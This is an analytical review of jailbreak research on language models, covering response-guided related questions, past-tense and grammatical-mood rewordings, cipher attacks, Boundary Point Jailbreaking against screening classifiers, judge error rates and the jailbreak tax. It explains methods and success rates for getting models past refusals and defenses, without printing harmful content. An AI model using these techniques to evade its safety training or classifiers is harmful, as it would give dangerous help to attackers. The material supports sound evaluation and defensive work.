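Changing the tense is one fixed way to reword a request. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether a model that refuses a harmful request also refuses ordinary questions that are close to it in meaning. They argued that most jailbreak tests measure deliberate misuse, while mistakes on ordinary questions affect the much larger number of people who aren't trying to break the model.

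### Measuring closeness

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

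Let x be the original request, x′ the new prompt and Enc the embedding model. Addepalli and colleagues allow any natural prompt x′ for which

1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε

where ε limits how far the new prompt may stray. A natural prompt is one that could plausibly occur in the text that models learn from. This applies to content as well as wording, so it excludes gibberish suffixes and also fluent role play that someone devised to fool a model.

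A small distance between two questions doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. "How do I light a campfire?" and "How do I put out a campfire?" share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. The researchers recognized that attackers could exploit this, and they did not use the embedding model to generate their questions. They measured the distances afterwards, so their main success rates include questions at any distance. In a separate analysis of GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as they required more similarity, from more than 90% with no minimum to close to 80% with a minimum of 0.7.

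*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of overrefusal, uses a scale that is cruder but easier to interpret. A rewording at the first level keeps every entity, event and action of the original, one at the second level may drop one of them, and one at the third may drop any number. A paraphrase belongs at the first level. The questions that Addepalli and colleagues generated often drop part of the original and also add new details, which the scale doesn't cover.

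### From a question to answers and back

Response-guided question augmentation (ReG-QA) has two steps. First, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the harmful request, each about 200 words long, from a model without safety training. They kept the answers that were long enough and that a judge rated as harmful. Second, for each remaining answer, GPT-4o wrote ten questions that would lead to it. Its instructions included nothing about jailbreaks or avoiding refusal, and the researchers never used the target model's responses to improve a question.

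Suppose a user makes a harmless request for a guide to growing tomatoes. One answer might explain that gardeners pinch out the side shoots, and GPT-4o might then write "When should side shoots come off a tomato plant?" This question is about a detail that appears in the answer but not in the request, whereas a paraphrase would ask for the same guide in other words.

As a baseline, Addepalli and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each request directly. Both methods produced about 1,000 questions for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The unaligned model gave only about 26 distinct answers per request on average, so they reused answers to reach 1,000 questions.

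### How common the failures are

The main comparison used the target models' default temperature of 1. Each question went to the target four times and counted as a jailbreak only if at least three of the four answers were harmful. On GPT-4, at least one related question worked for 82% of requests, compared with 41% for paraphrases. The rates were 93% and 66% on GPT-3.5, and 82% and 36% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

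The advantage of related questions over paraphrases varied by subject. On GPT-4, paraphrases worked for one of the ten requests about physical harm, and related questions worked for all ten. For disinformation, paraphrases worked for one request and related questions for only three. Past-tense rewording also worked less well on disinformation, perhaps because so many of those requests are for a finished piece of writing.

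We can learn little about how often the model fails from a success rate that counts a request if even one of 1,000 questions works. For GPT-4o, the researchers therefore also counted the requests for which at least ten or at least 100 questions worked. This test used a temperature of 0 and one answer per question.

| Questions sent to GPT-4o | At least 1 worked | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average per request |
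|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to an average of 36 in 1,000 related questions, or about 3.6%. For 92 of the 100 requests, fewer than one question in ten worked. Someone who asked a single related question would therefore usually have received a refusal or a harmless answer. Over 90% of the requests had at least one related question that worked, but FAR.AI, which published the talk, misreports this as GPT-4o complying with over 90% of reworded requests.

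The successes were also unevenly spread across requests. Eleven requests had none, 21 had one to nine, and 60 had ten to 99. If every question had had the same 3.6% chance of success, practically every request would have had at least ten. For most requests, then, successes were uncommon among the related questions but easy to find by asking enough of them. Some requests are much harder to jailbreak. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) picked out weapons and drug requests on which thousands of generated prompts had failed against newer open models.

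Mistakes by the judge affect the three thresholds differently. GPT-4o mini, the judge in this study, marked 10.5% of the safe answers in a human-labeled set as unsafe. Its error rate on GPT-4o's answers must have been lower, since it marked only 3.6% of them as harmful. But even an error rate of 0.2%, spread evenly, would produce at least one false success for 86% of the requests. It would almost never produce ten for the same request, so the 68% is much firmer evidence than the 89%.

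The judge also received the new question instead of the original request. An answer could therefore count if it was harmful and specific in reply to a narrower question, even if it would have been of little use to someone making the original request. The judge's instructions did exclude harmless questions and vague answers, but the rates still aren't directly comparable with those for the past tense, or with the 78% that random search reached on GPT-4 in JailbreakBench, where the judge received the original request.

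### Reused prompts against defended models

Some defenses rely on the fragility of optimized prompts. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and checks whether the jailbreak still works on most of them. Another defense replaces some words with synonyms, and a third deletes words that are not in an English dictionary. Such changes usually break a gibberish suffix but leave the meaning of an ordinary question mostly intact.

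Addepalli and colleagues compared four attacks on GPT-3.5 with and without these defenses.

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Synonyms | Non-dictionary words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions | 95% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Template with random search | 93% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| PAIR | 71% | 5% | 21% | 18% |
| GCG | 47% | 0% | 15% | 9% |

The related questions held up well, but the comparison is unfair to the other attacks. The other attacks' nine success rates under defense are identical to those that Chao and colleagues published in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that each attack had found for the undefended model and sent them to the defended one without optimizing them again. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

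Related questions had other advantages. Each request came with up to 1,000 questions, and only one had to succeed, whereas JailbreakBench stored one prompt per request for each rival attack. Addepalli and colleagues also used different models as judge and within the defenses. GPT-3.5 was an especially favorable choice of target, because the stored random-search prompts still worked for 56% of the requests with SmoothLLM on GPT-4.

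The researchers call their method an adaptive attack on defenses of this kind. They didn't tailor it to any particular defense, so it isn't adaptive in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. Still, its results show that a defense designed to disrupt strange text offers little protection against a clear question. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well the other attacks would have worked with further optimization.

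### How natural the questions are

Addepalli and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their questions are natural. In the first test, GPT-4o chose the most natural and direct prompt from a list of successful jailbreaks by different methods, and it chose the related question for 96% of the requests. But the researchers had instructed it to avoid hypothetical scenarios and meaningless symbols, which are typical of the rival attacks, so the result was almost certain in advance.

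The second test measured how probable each prompt's wording was under a language model, using the log-probability of its least likely stretch of five words. The average was −48 for the original requests, −55 for the related questions and −368 for the random-search prompts. The related questions were also short, averaging 101 characters compared with 86 for the originals. PAIR's prompts scored −58, although they average 502 characters and often set up elaborate fictions. The measure therefore detects gibberish well but is weak evidence of whether anyone would ask the question.

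The borrowed details are the harder problem. A beginner who wants to grow tomatoes doesn't know that side shoots matter, so the question about them is natural only from someone who has already read part of an answer. People do ask such questions, especially as follow-ups, but the study uses them as alternative ways to make the original request, which is less natural.

Details may also help directly. *GuidedBench* (2025) added descriptions of the things and actions that a harmful answer should contain to a set of harmful questions. The measured success rate rose for every jailbreak method tested. Part of this increase probably comes from the scoring, because the descriptions were taken from the same guidelines that the judge used to grade the answers. Addepalli and colleagues' own explanation is that safety training teaches a model to recognize certain words and their near equivalents. A paraphrase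 stays close to those words, while a detail from an answer takes the question outside what the training covered. They didn't test this explanation directly.

Filtering for harmful answers was not essential to the result. When both steps used models based on Gemini and the answers were not filtered for length or harmfulness, at least one related question worked on Gemma-2-9B for 88% of the requests, compared with 91% in the standard setup. However, the unfiltered answers still came from a model that was willing to answer harmful requests.

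This dependence makes ReG-QA more useful as a test than as an attack. Anyone who can run the first step already has a harmful answer and has little need for another from GPT-4o. But a developer can use the method to find gaps in a model's refusals, and could use the questions it generates as training data.

### Answering questions and writing them

GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests at a temperature of 0. But when asked, it wrote questions from harmful answers, and many of those questions then drew harmful answers from GPT-4o itself. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training from question to answer doesn't carry over to going from answer to question. They compare this with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A.

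GPT-4o does write questions for harmful texts when asked, but this may not be a failure to generalize. The person asking has already supplied the text, and a list of questions adds much less danger than the text itself. Moderators and researchers have good reasons to ask for such lists. A developer might reasonably let the model comply, in which case the model has learned a sensible distinction between writing questions about a harmful text and writing the text.

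To show that safety training had failed to transfer, one would need to compare how often the model refuses a harmful question with how often it refuses a writing task whose output is as harmful as the answer. ReG-QA's success doesn't provide that comparison. The researchers also note that the method doesn't need a safety-trained model for the second step. The asymmetry mainly makes the method convenient, because anyone can use a capable commercial model to write the questions.

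### Whether models had trained on the test

The six models in the detailed comparison fall into two groups. The table shows how many of the original requests worked at least once in 100 attempts at a temperature of 0.5, and how many of the 1,000 reworded questions worked on average.

| Model | Original requests, 100 attempts | Related questions, average | Paraphrases, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 36 | 22 |
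| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3% | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | 123 | 264 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50% | 71 | 182 |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 95 | 357 |

The first three models almost never complied with the original requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that developers had included the JailbreakBench requests in those models' training data. On the older or less protected models, paraphrases worked more often than related questions, presumably because any version of the request had a fair chance of working and a paraphrase stays closer to the original. On the newer models, paraphrases worked less often than related questions, as we would expect if training had covered the original requests and others very similar to them.

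Better general safety training would produce the same pattern, though, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A model that had never seen the benchmark but had learned to refuse openly harmful requests would also refuse all the originals and most paraphrases, and sometimes fail on less obvious questions.

Other evidence is mixed. Developers do seem to respond to published material. After Chao and colleagues published their collection of jailbreak prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, and they suspected that OpenAI had patched the models. But 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests came from older public collections, and if developers had trained on those, attacks should have succeeded less often on them than on the new requests. In JailbreakBench's own tests, random search worked on GPT-4 for 89% of the requests from AdvBench and 73% of the newly written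 ones. This is only weak evidence that developers didn't train on the older requests, because Chao and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of subjects, and GPT-4 is older than the models under suspicion.

Golchin and Wetter make a weaker, more easily supported claim that safety training relies on the kind of loaded wording found in public test sets, whether or not it includes the test questions. They had GPT-5.1 replace such wording with neutral terms and move each request to an invented setting. They counted an answer as a success only if it served the original purpose and was usable in the real world. On 207 distinct AdvBench requests, a single rewrite raised the average success rate across ten models from 3.9% to 87.5%. The rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4% to 79.7% on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

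These rates are far above the 3.6% of related questions that worked on GPT-4o, partly because Golchin and Wetter designed their rewrites to avoid refusal. The rewrites changed the setting as well as the words, so the results don't show how much the loaded words alone contributed. GPT-5.1 also did both the rewriting and the judging. Still, a model would fail in this way whether it had memorized individual questions or learned to react to their style, and it could learn to react to the style even if the test had never leaked.

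A set of unpublished requests would give a clearer answer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), another test of refusals, recommends keeping a portion private for this reason, but acknowledges that it is not known how serious the problem is for safety benchmarks. If a model refused the public requests much more reliably than private ones of equal difficulty, training on the benchmark would be the likely cause.

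### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Later work has confirmed that related prompts can get past refusal training. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness as a "natural distribution shift" and exploits it with harmless-looking prompts about people and things connected to the original request. A critic could object that the model was answering a different question. Two studies from 2026 largely avoid this objection by keeping the meaning of the request the same.

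In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 open models, with ten attempts per request. Conditional sentences worked best on every model. Their increase in success rate over direct commands ranged from 15 percentage points on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to 71 points on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus.

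The researchers also trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction set in which 1% of the examples were refusal examples. In one version of the set, the refusal examples were all commands, and in the other they took a mixture of forms. The success rates within ten attempts were as follows.

| Form of the harmful request | Refusal examples all commands | Refusal examples in mixed forms |
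|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Question about the present | 38% | 10% |
| Question about the future | 40% | 11% |
| Question about the past | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional sentence | 85% | 8% |

The first column includes present-tense questions, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not include in their experiment. For this model, turning a command into a question accounted for 38 of the 58 points, and the past tense added the other 20. The question form may also partly explain why Addepalli and colleagues' paraphrases succeeded, since they often turned commands into questions.

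Klerings and colleagues say mixed training cut the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for conditional sentences. After mixed training, the worst case was commands, at 23%. There were few refusal examples in total, and spreading them over more forms left fewer for commands, while the ordinary instructions in the training set were still mostly commands. The researchers suspect that a larger training set would reduce this side effect.

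*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested a rewording that turns a harmful statement into a question, so that it no longer endorses the claim, and then adds a separate element that answers yes. The complete message means the same as the original statement. The researchers used 300 requests that the image generator GPT-Image-2 had refused in an earlier run. It returned an image for 16% of them when the plain statement was sent again and for 43% with the question and affirmation. Nearly all of those images endorsed the original claim.

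The gap is wider than it would be for typical requests because Xu and colleagues chose requests that had already failed as statements. On 100 randomly chosen prompts from the same collection, the rates were 78% and 91%. They found a similar pattern in text with the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which refused 30% of the statements, 8% of the questions and 19% of the questions followed by a yes. Adding the yes gave the questions the same meaning as the statements, but it restored only about half of the lost refusals.

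## What a success rate measures

The past-tense experiments are best known for an 88% success rate on GPT-4o. That rate would have been 65% with a different judge, or 57% with one attempt per request instead of 20, though the model would have been no safer. The success rate also doesn't show whether an attacker could have used the answers.

### Three judges

Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored their results with three judges. The table covers five of their ten models and shows the share of the 100 requests for which at least one of 20 past-tense attempts succeeded.

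| Model | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 50% | 82% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27% | 9% | 32% |

The GPT-4 judge counts an answer as a success only if it rates the answer 10 out of 10. The Llama-3 judge labels each answer "safe" or "unsafe", and its instructions require it to label an answer "safe" if the answer opens with agreement but then provides nothing harmful. The rule-based judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

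The rule-based judge therefore counts a refusal in unusual words as a jailbreak. On direct requests, it counted 13% of GPT-4o's responses and 34% of GPT-4o mini's as successful jailbreaks, while the GPT-4 judge counted 1% for each. The rule-based judge can also miss a jailbreak, because a full set of instructions may include a warning that contains one of the refusal phrases. This may be why its success rate for past-tense requests to GPT-4o is lower than the GPT-4 judge's, even though the GPT-4 judge applies a much stricter standard.

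The choice of judge affects the order of the models as well as their success rates. Of the five models in the table, R2D2 has the highest rate when GPT-4 is the judge, GPT-4o has the highest when Llama-3 is the judge, and o1-preview has the highest when the rule is used. A developer could pick the judge that made its own model look best.

A judge can still mislabel answers after it has been checked against people. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 answers and took the majority label as correct. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' on 90.3% of the answers and Llama-3 70B's on 90.7%, but the rule-based judge's matched on only 56.0%. The rule-based judge flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers as harmful, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4 and 11.6% for Llama-3. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar gap on 100 other answers, with 92%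 agreement for GPT-4 and 62% for a keyword judge.

By this test, GPT-4 and Llama-3 are equally good judges, and Llama-3 is if anything slightly more lenient. Yet they differ by 23 points on GPT-4o's past-tense answers. Many of those answers are probably borderline, such as histories with some practical detail, and the two sets of instructions lead to different verdicts on them. Each request also gets 20 attempts, which gives the more lenient judge 20 chances to find a success.

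### How judges go wrong

A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge counts as harmful. Such an answer often looks cooperative but contains little of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 responded, but its full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

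Judges also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. Putting harmless framing around a harmful text reversed these models' verdicts at least 57% of the time, and a single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough.

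Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose both models give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge's error rates for each model and each attack, not just its overall accuracy.

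*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, compares four specialized judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds them only slightly more accurate than chance. People labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the test left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. The result still matters because flagged answers are the ones a success rate counts as successes. Using a panel of judges may not help much, since on several kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong.

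### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If every request had p = 0.57, the chance of failing all K = 20 attempts would be about one in 20 million. The past-tense attack on GPT-4o failed on 12 of the 100 requests because some were much harder than others. The following example uses invented numbers to show one mix of easier and harder requests that would produce this result.

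| Requests | Chance per attempt | Expected successes after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 38 | 25% | 9.5 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| 12 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 57.0 | 85.9 | 87.9 |

This mixture matches the measured 57% and 88% and levels off after about ten attempts, as the real curve did. Many other mixtures would also fit. The 12 requests at the bottom could still have a small chance of success, since a request with a 1% chance per attempt would fail on all 20 attempts 82% of the time.

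Two models with the same average success rate can also pose very different risks. Suppose one model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every attempt. Both have a success rate of 20% on a single attempt. After 49 attempts at each request, the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this on Llama-2 chat models. As they raised the temperature, the single-attempt rate stayed at around 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts kept climbing because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

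Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an 89% success rate for their method on Llama-2-Chat-13B and 31% for GCG. The rate for their method was based on choosing from 392 sampled answers per request, while the rate for GCG was based on one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

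A jailbreak should therefore have to outperform the plain request repeated the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that was judged harmful. In an earlier evaluation with these requests, the best jailbreak was the EPFL attack, at 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues say that many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about paid subscriptions on adult websites. The two figures also come from different judges, so the comparison doesn't show that the EPFL attack has no effect.

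Repetition alone can't explain the past-tense result either. When Addepalli and colleagues tried each direct request 100 times on GPT-4o, at least one attempt succeeded for only 3% of the requests. They used a different judge and temperature, but the gap between 3% and 88% is too wide for those differences to matter much.

### When to count the best attempt

The best of many attempts is the right measure for a determined attacker who can retry easily and recognize a good answer. A model that refuses nine times out of ten does little to keep dangerous instructions from such a person. The test should allow as many attempts as an attacker could make before the provider noticed and closed the account.

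For ordinary users, the rate per prompt is more informative because it estimates how often someone who asks once will get a harmful answer. It also suits comparisons of two wordings and attacks in which each failure risks detection. It matters too when the attacker can't tell good answers from bad ones. In the experiments, the judge picked out the successful attempt, but a novice with 20 sets of chemical instructions has no judge to pick out the only correct set.

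The judge also makes more mistakes when there are more attempts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, a request with 20 harmless answers would have an 18% chance of being wrongly counted as a success. Requiring two flagged answers would lower that chance to 1.7%. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. It also proposes multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. An 80% success rate with a precision of 0.6 would become 48%.

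In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, until the judge flags an answer. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed and assumes each success rests on a single flagged answer. If three answers were flagged and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one was actually harmful would be 94%, compared with 60% for a single flagged answer.

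### The jailbreak tax

Even if compliance is judged perfectly, it doesn't show whether an attacker would get what they wanted. Instructions for a weapon may be wrong even if they are detailed and confidently worded, and few people are qualified to check them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing jailbreaks on questions with known answers. They used a standing instruction or fine-tuning to make models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded math problems to involve things like bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing safety training led it to refuse. They used a matching set about unicorns and magic potions to check whether the odd subject alone made the problems harder.

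The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under the jailbreak:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but only 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax (the relative drop in accuracy) is 33%.

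The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 92% of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics under PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced its accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got past more than 99% of the refusals, and the model lost up to 26% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, and the tax was no lower on larger Llama models.

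Anthropic's researchers reached a different conclusion about capable models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a careful attacker would. Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

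| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

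Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four sets was only about 3.5%. For Haiku 4.5, the figures probably understate the damage, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. GPQA has four options per question, so 39.1% accuracy is only 14 points better than chance.

The two studies disagree partly because they used different attacks. Of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 often failed because it couldn't decode the question, which a more capable model can do. But if PAIR's rewriting makes a question confusing, even a larger target may not be able to work out the original. The jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance much less in Anthropic's tests, usually by under 10% for every model above Haiku 4.5. GCG's suffixes barely reduced it, even for Haiku 4.5.

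The most worrying jailbreak was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past the separate classifiers screening Claude's conversations. It evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on the three models they protect, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. That seems right as a rule for safety planning, although their evidence comes from one family of models and from harmless questions.

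Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out biology research tasks with tools, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. Some of the jailbreaks required the model to keep working in cipher, which it did only part of the time, so a better-designed attack might reduce the score less.

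### Grading the answer

A graded score combines willingness and quality in one number. In StrongREJECT, a language model notes whether the answer refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. A vague answer scores close to zero even though the model didn't refuse.

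Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's scores were too high by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.484 for a search for refusal phrases and 0.152 for the GPT-4 grading instructions used in the EPFL papers. The EPFL researchers counted only the top grade as a success, which should have removed some of that excess.

Of 37 jailbreaks tested on GPT-4o, only two had an average score above 0.5, and the best scored 0.74. But choosing the most effective jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95. So most of the jailbreaks were much weaker than their inventors had reported, but the model was about as vulnerable as the high success rates they reported implied. Taking the highest of 37 scores for each request tends to pick scores that are too high by mistake, so 0.95 is probably somewhat too high.

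A convincing answer can still be false, so StrongREJECT doesn't replace tests with known answers. Newer proposals focus on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that every paper report its judge's errors on a sample labeled by people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges do better, though they are still only 70% accurate on average. Such a set makes comparisons steadier but leaves out the harms that are hardest to judge, which may include subtle propaganda.

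### Which 2024 results hold up

The central past-tense finding holds in every check that the published figures allow. Under all three judges, the past tense has a higher success rate than direct requests on every model, and a higher rate than the future tense on nine of the ten. The exception is R2D2, where the past tense is slightly higher under the GPT-4 judge, but the future tense is higher under the Llama-3 judge (65% to 56%) and the rule-based judge (87% to 79%).

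The finding that o1 was nearly as vulnerable as GPT-4o is less certain. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack success rate for o1-mini was only four points below that for GPT-4o, but with Llama-3 as judge, the rates for both o1 models were 15 points below it. The larger gap fits the researchers' impression that the o1 answers were less informative.

The 100% rates in the suffix and prefilling experiments mean that Andriushchenko and colleagues found at least one top-rated answer for each of 50 requests. From 50 successes in 50 trials, we can infer with 95% confidence that the attack would work on at least 94% of similar requests, if the judge rated the answers correctly. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found reason to doubt the judge only for Claude 2.1. Prefilling has since also worked on open models in FAR.AI's stricter tests.

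The size of the improvement over earlier attacks is much less certain, because several of the older rates were measured on different requests or scored by different judges. The result for related questions is most reliable in its stricter form, which required at least ten successes per request.

None of the 2024 papers measured the jailbreak tax, and neither study of the tax included past-tense or related questions. These are ordinary questions that the model doesn't have to decode, so they may reduce its accuracy only slightly, even where the new wording makes a correct answer less useful to an attacker.

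## Why refusal covers some rewordings and misses others

In the experiments with tenses and related questions, a model refuses a request but answers a rewording that seeks the same harmful content. Its refusal therefore depends on the form of the request as well as the harm.

### What the argument needs

We can credit a rewording with getting past a refusal only if the model consistently refuses the direct request. If it refuses only half of the time, someone who rewords the request and gets an answer may just have been lucky on the second try. GPT-4o is consistent enough, since only 3% of the direct requests drew a harmful answer when each was repeated 100 times. The refusal also has to come from the model. When a separate filter blocks a request, as OpenAI's filters often did in the o1 tests, we don't learn what the model would have done.

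Showing that the rewording seeks the same content is harder. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and found that this removed the refusal. But a model that explains how a lock works and won't say how to open one without a key is responding to a difference in content, as its developer presumably intended. The past-tense experiments partly avoid this problem because the judge compared each answer with the original request.

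If both conditions hold, the conclusion follows, but it does not show how much a request's form matters compared with its harm. It also does not show that the model is wrong to consider the form, since people have legitimate reasons to ask about history.

Klerings and colleagues tested the role of form without rewording any prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find one in Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands. They then strengthened this feature while the model read harmful prompts that weren't commands. The model refused all 97 prompts it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned only 18% of the answers into refusals.

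The perfect score is weaker evidence than the comparison with random features, because the researchers had chosen a strength that pushed the model's refusal signal past its usual threshold. The same change made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the borderline harmless prompts it had previously answered. Weakening the feature in harmful commands produced harmful answers only 8% of the time and harmless answers another 23%. Phrasing a request as a command therefore makes this model more likely to refuse, but harmful content is often enough for a refusal without that phrasing.

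### Across languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a request but keeps its content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that refusal training generalizes across languages, which makes its failure across tenses look odd. One study they cite for this is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024).

Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train models on about 24,600 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Training in English reduced toxicity in the other languages too, and it worked better for languages that the model represents similarly to English. But the models learned to avoid toxic text rather than to refuse requests, and Li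 and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found limited transfer between languages for refusing malicious instructions.

Later tests of refusal itself support those earlier studies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages and measured how often three open models complied with them.

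| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

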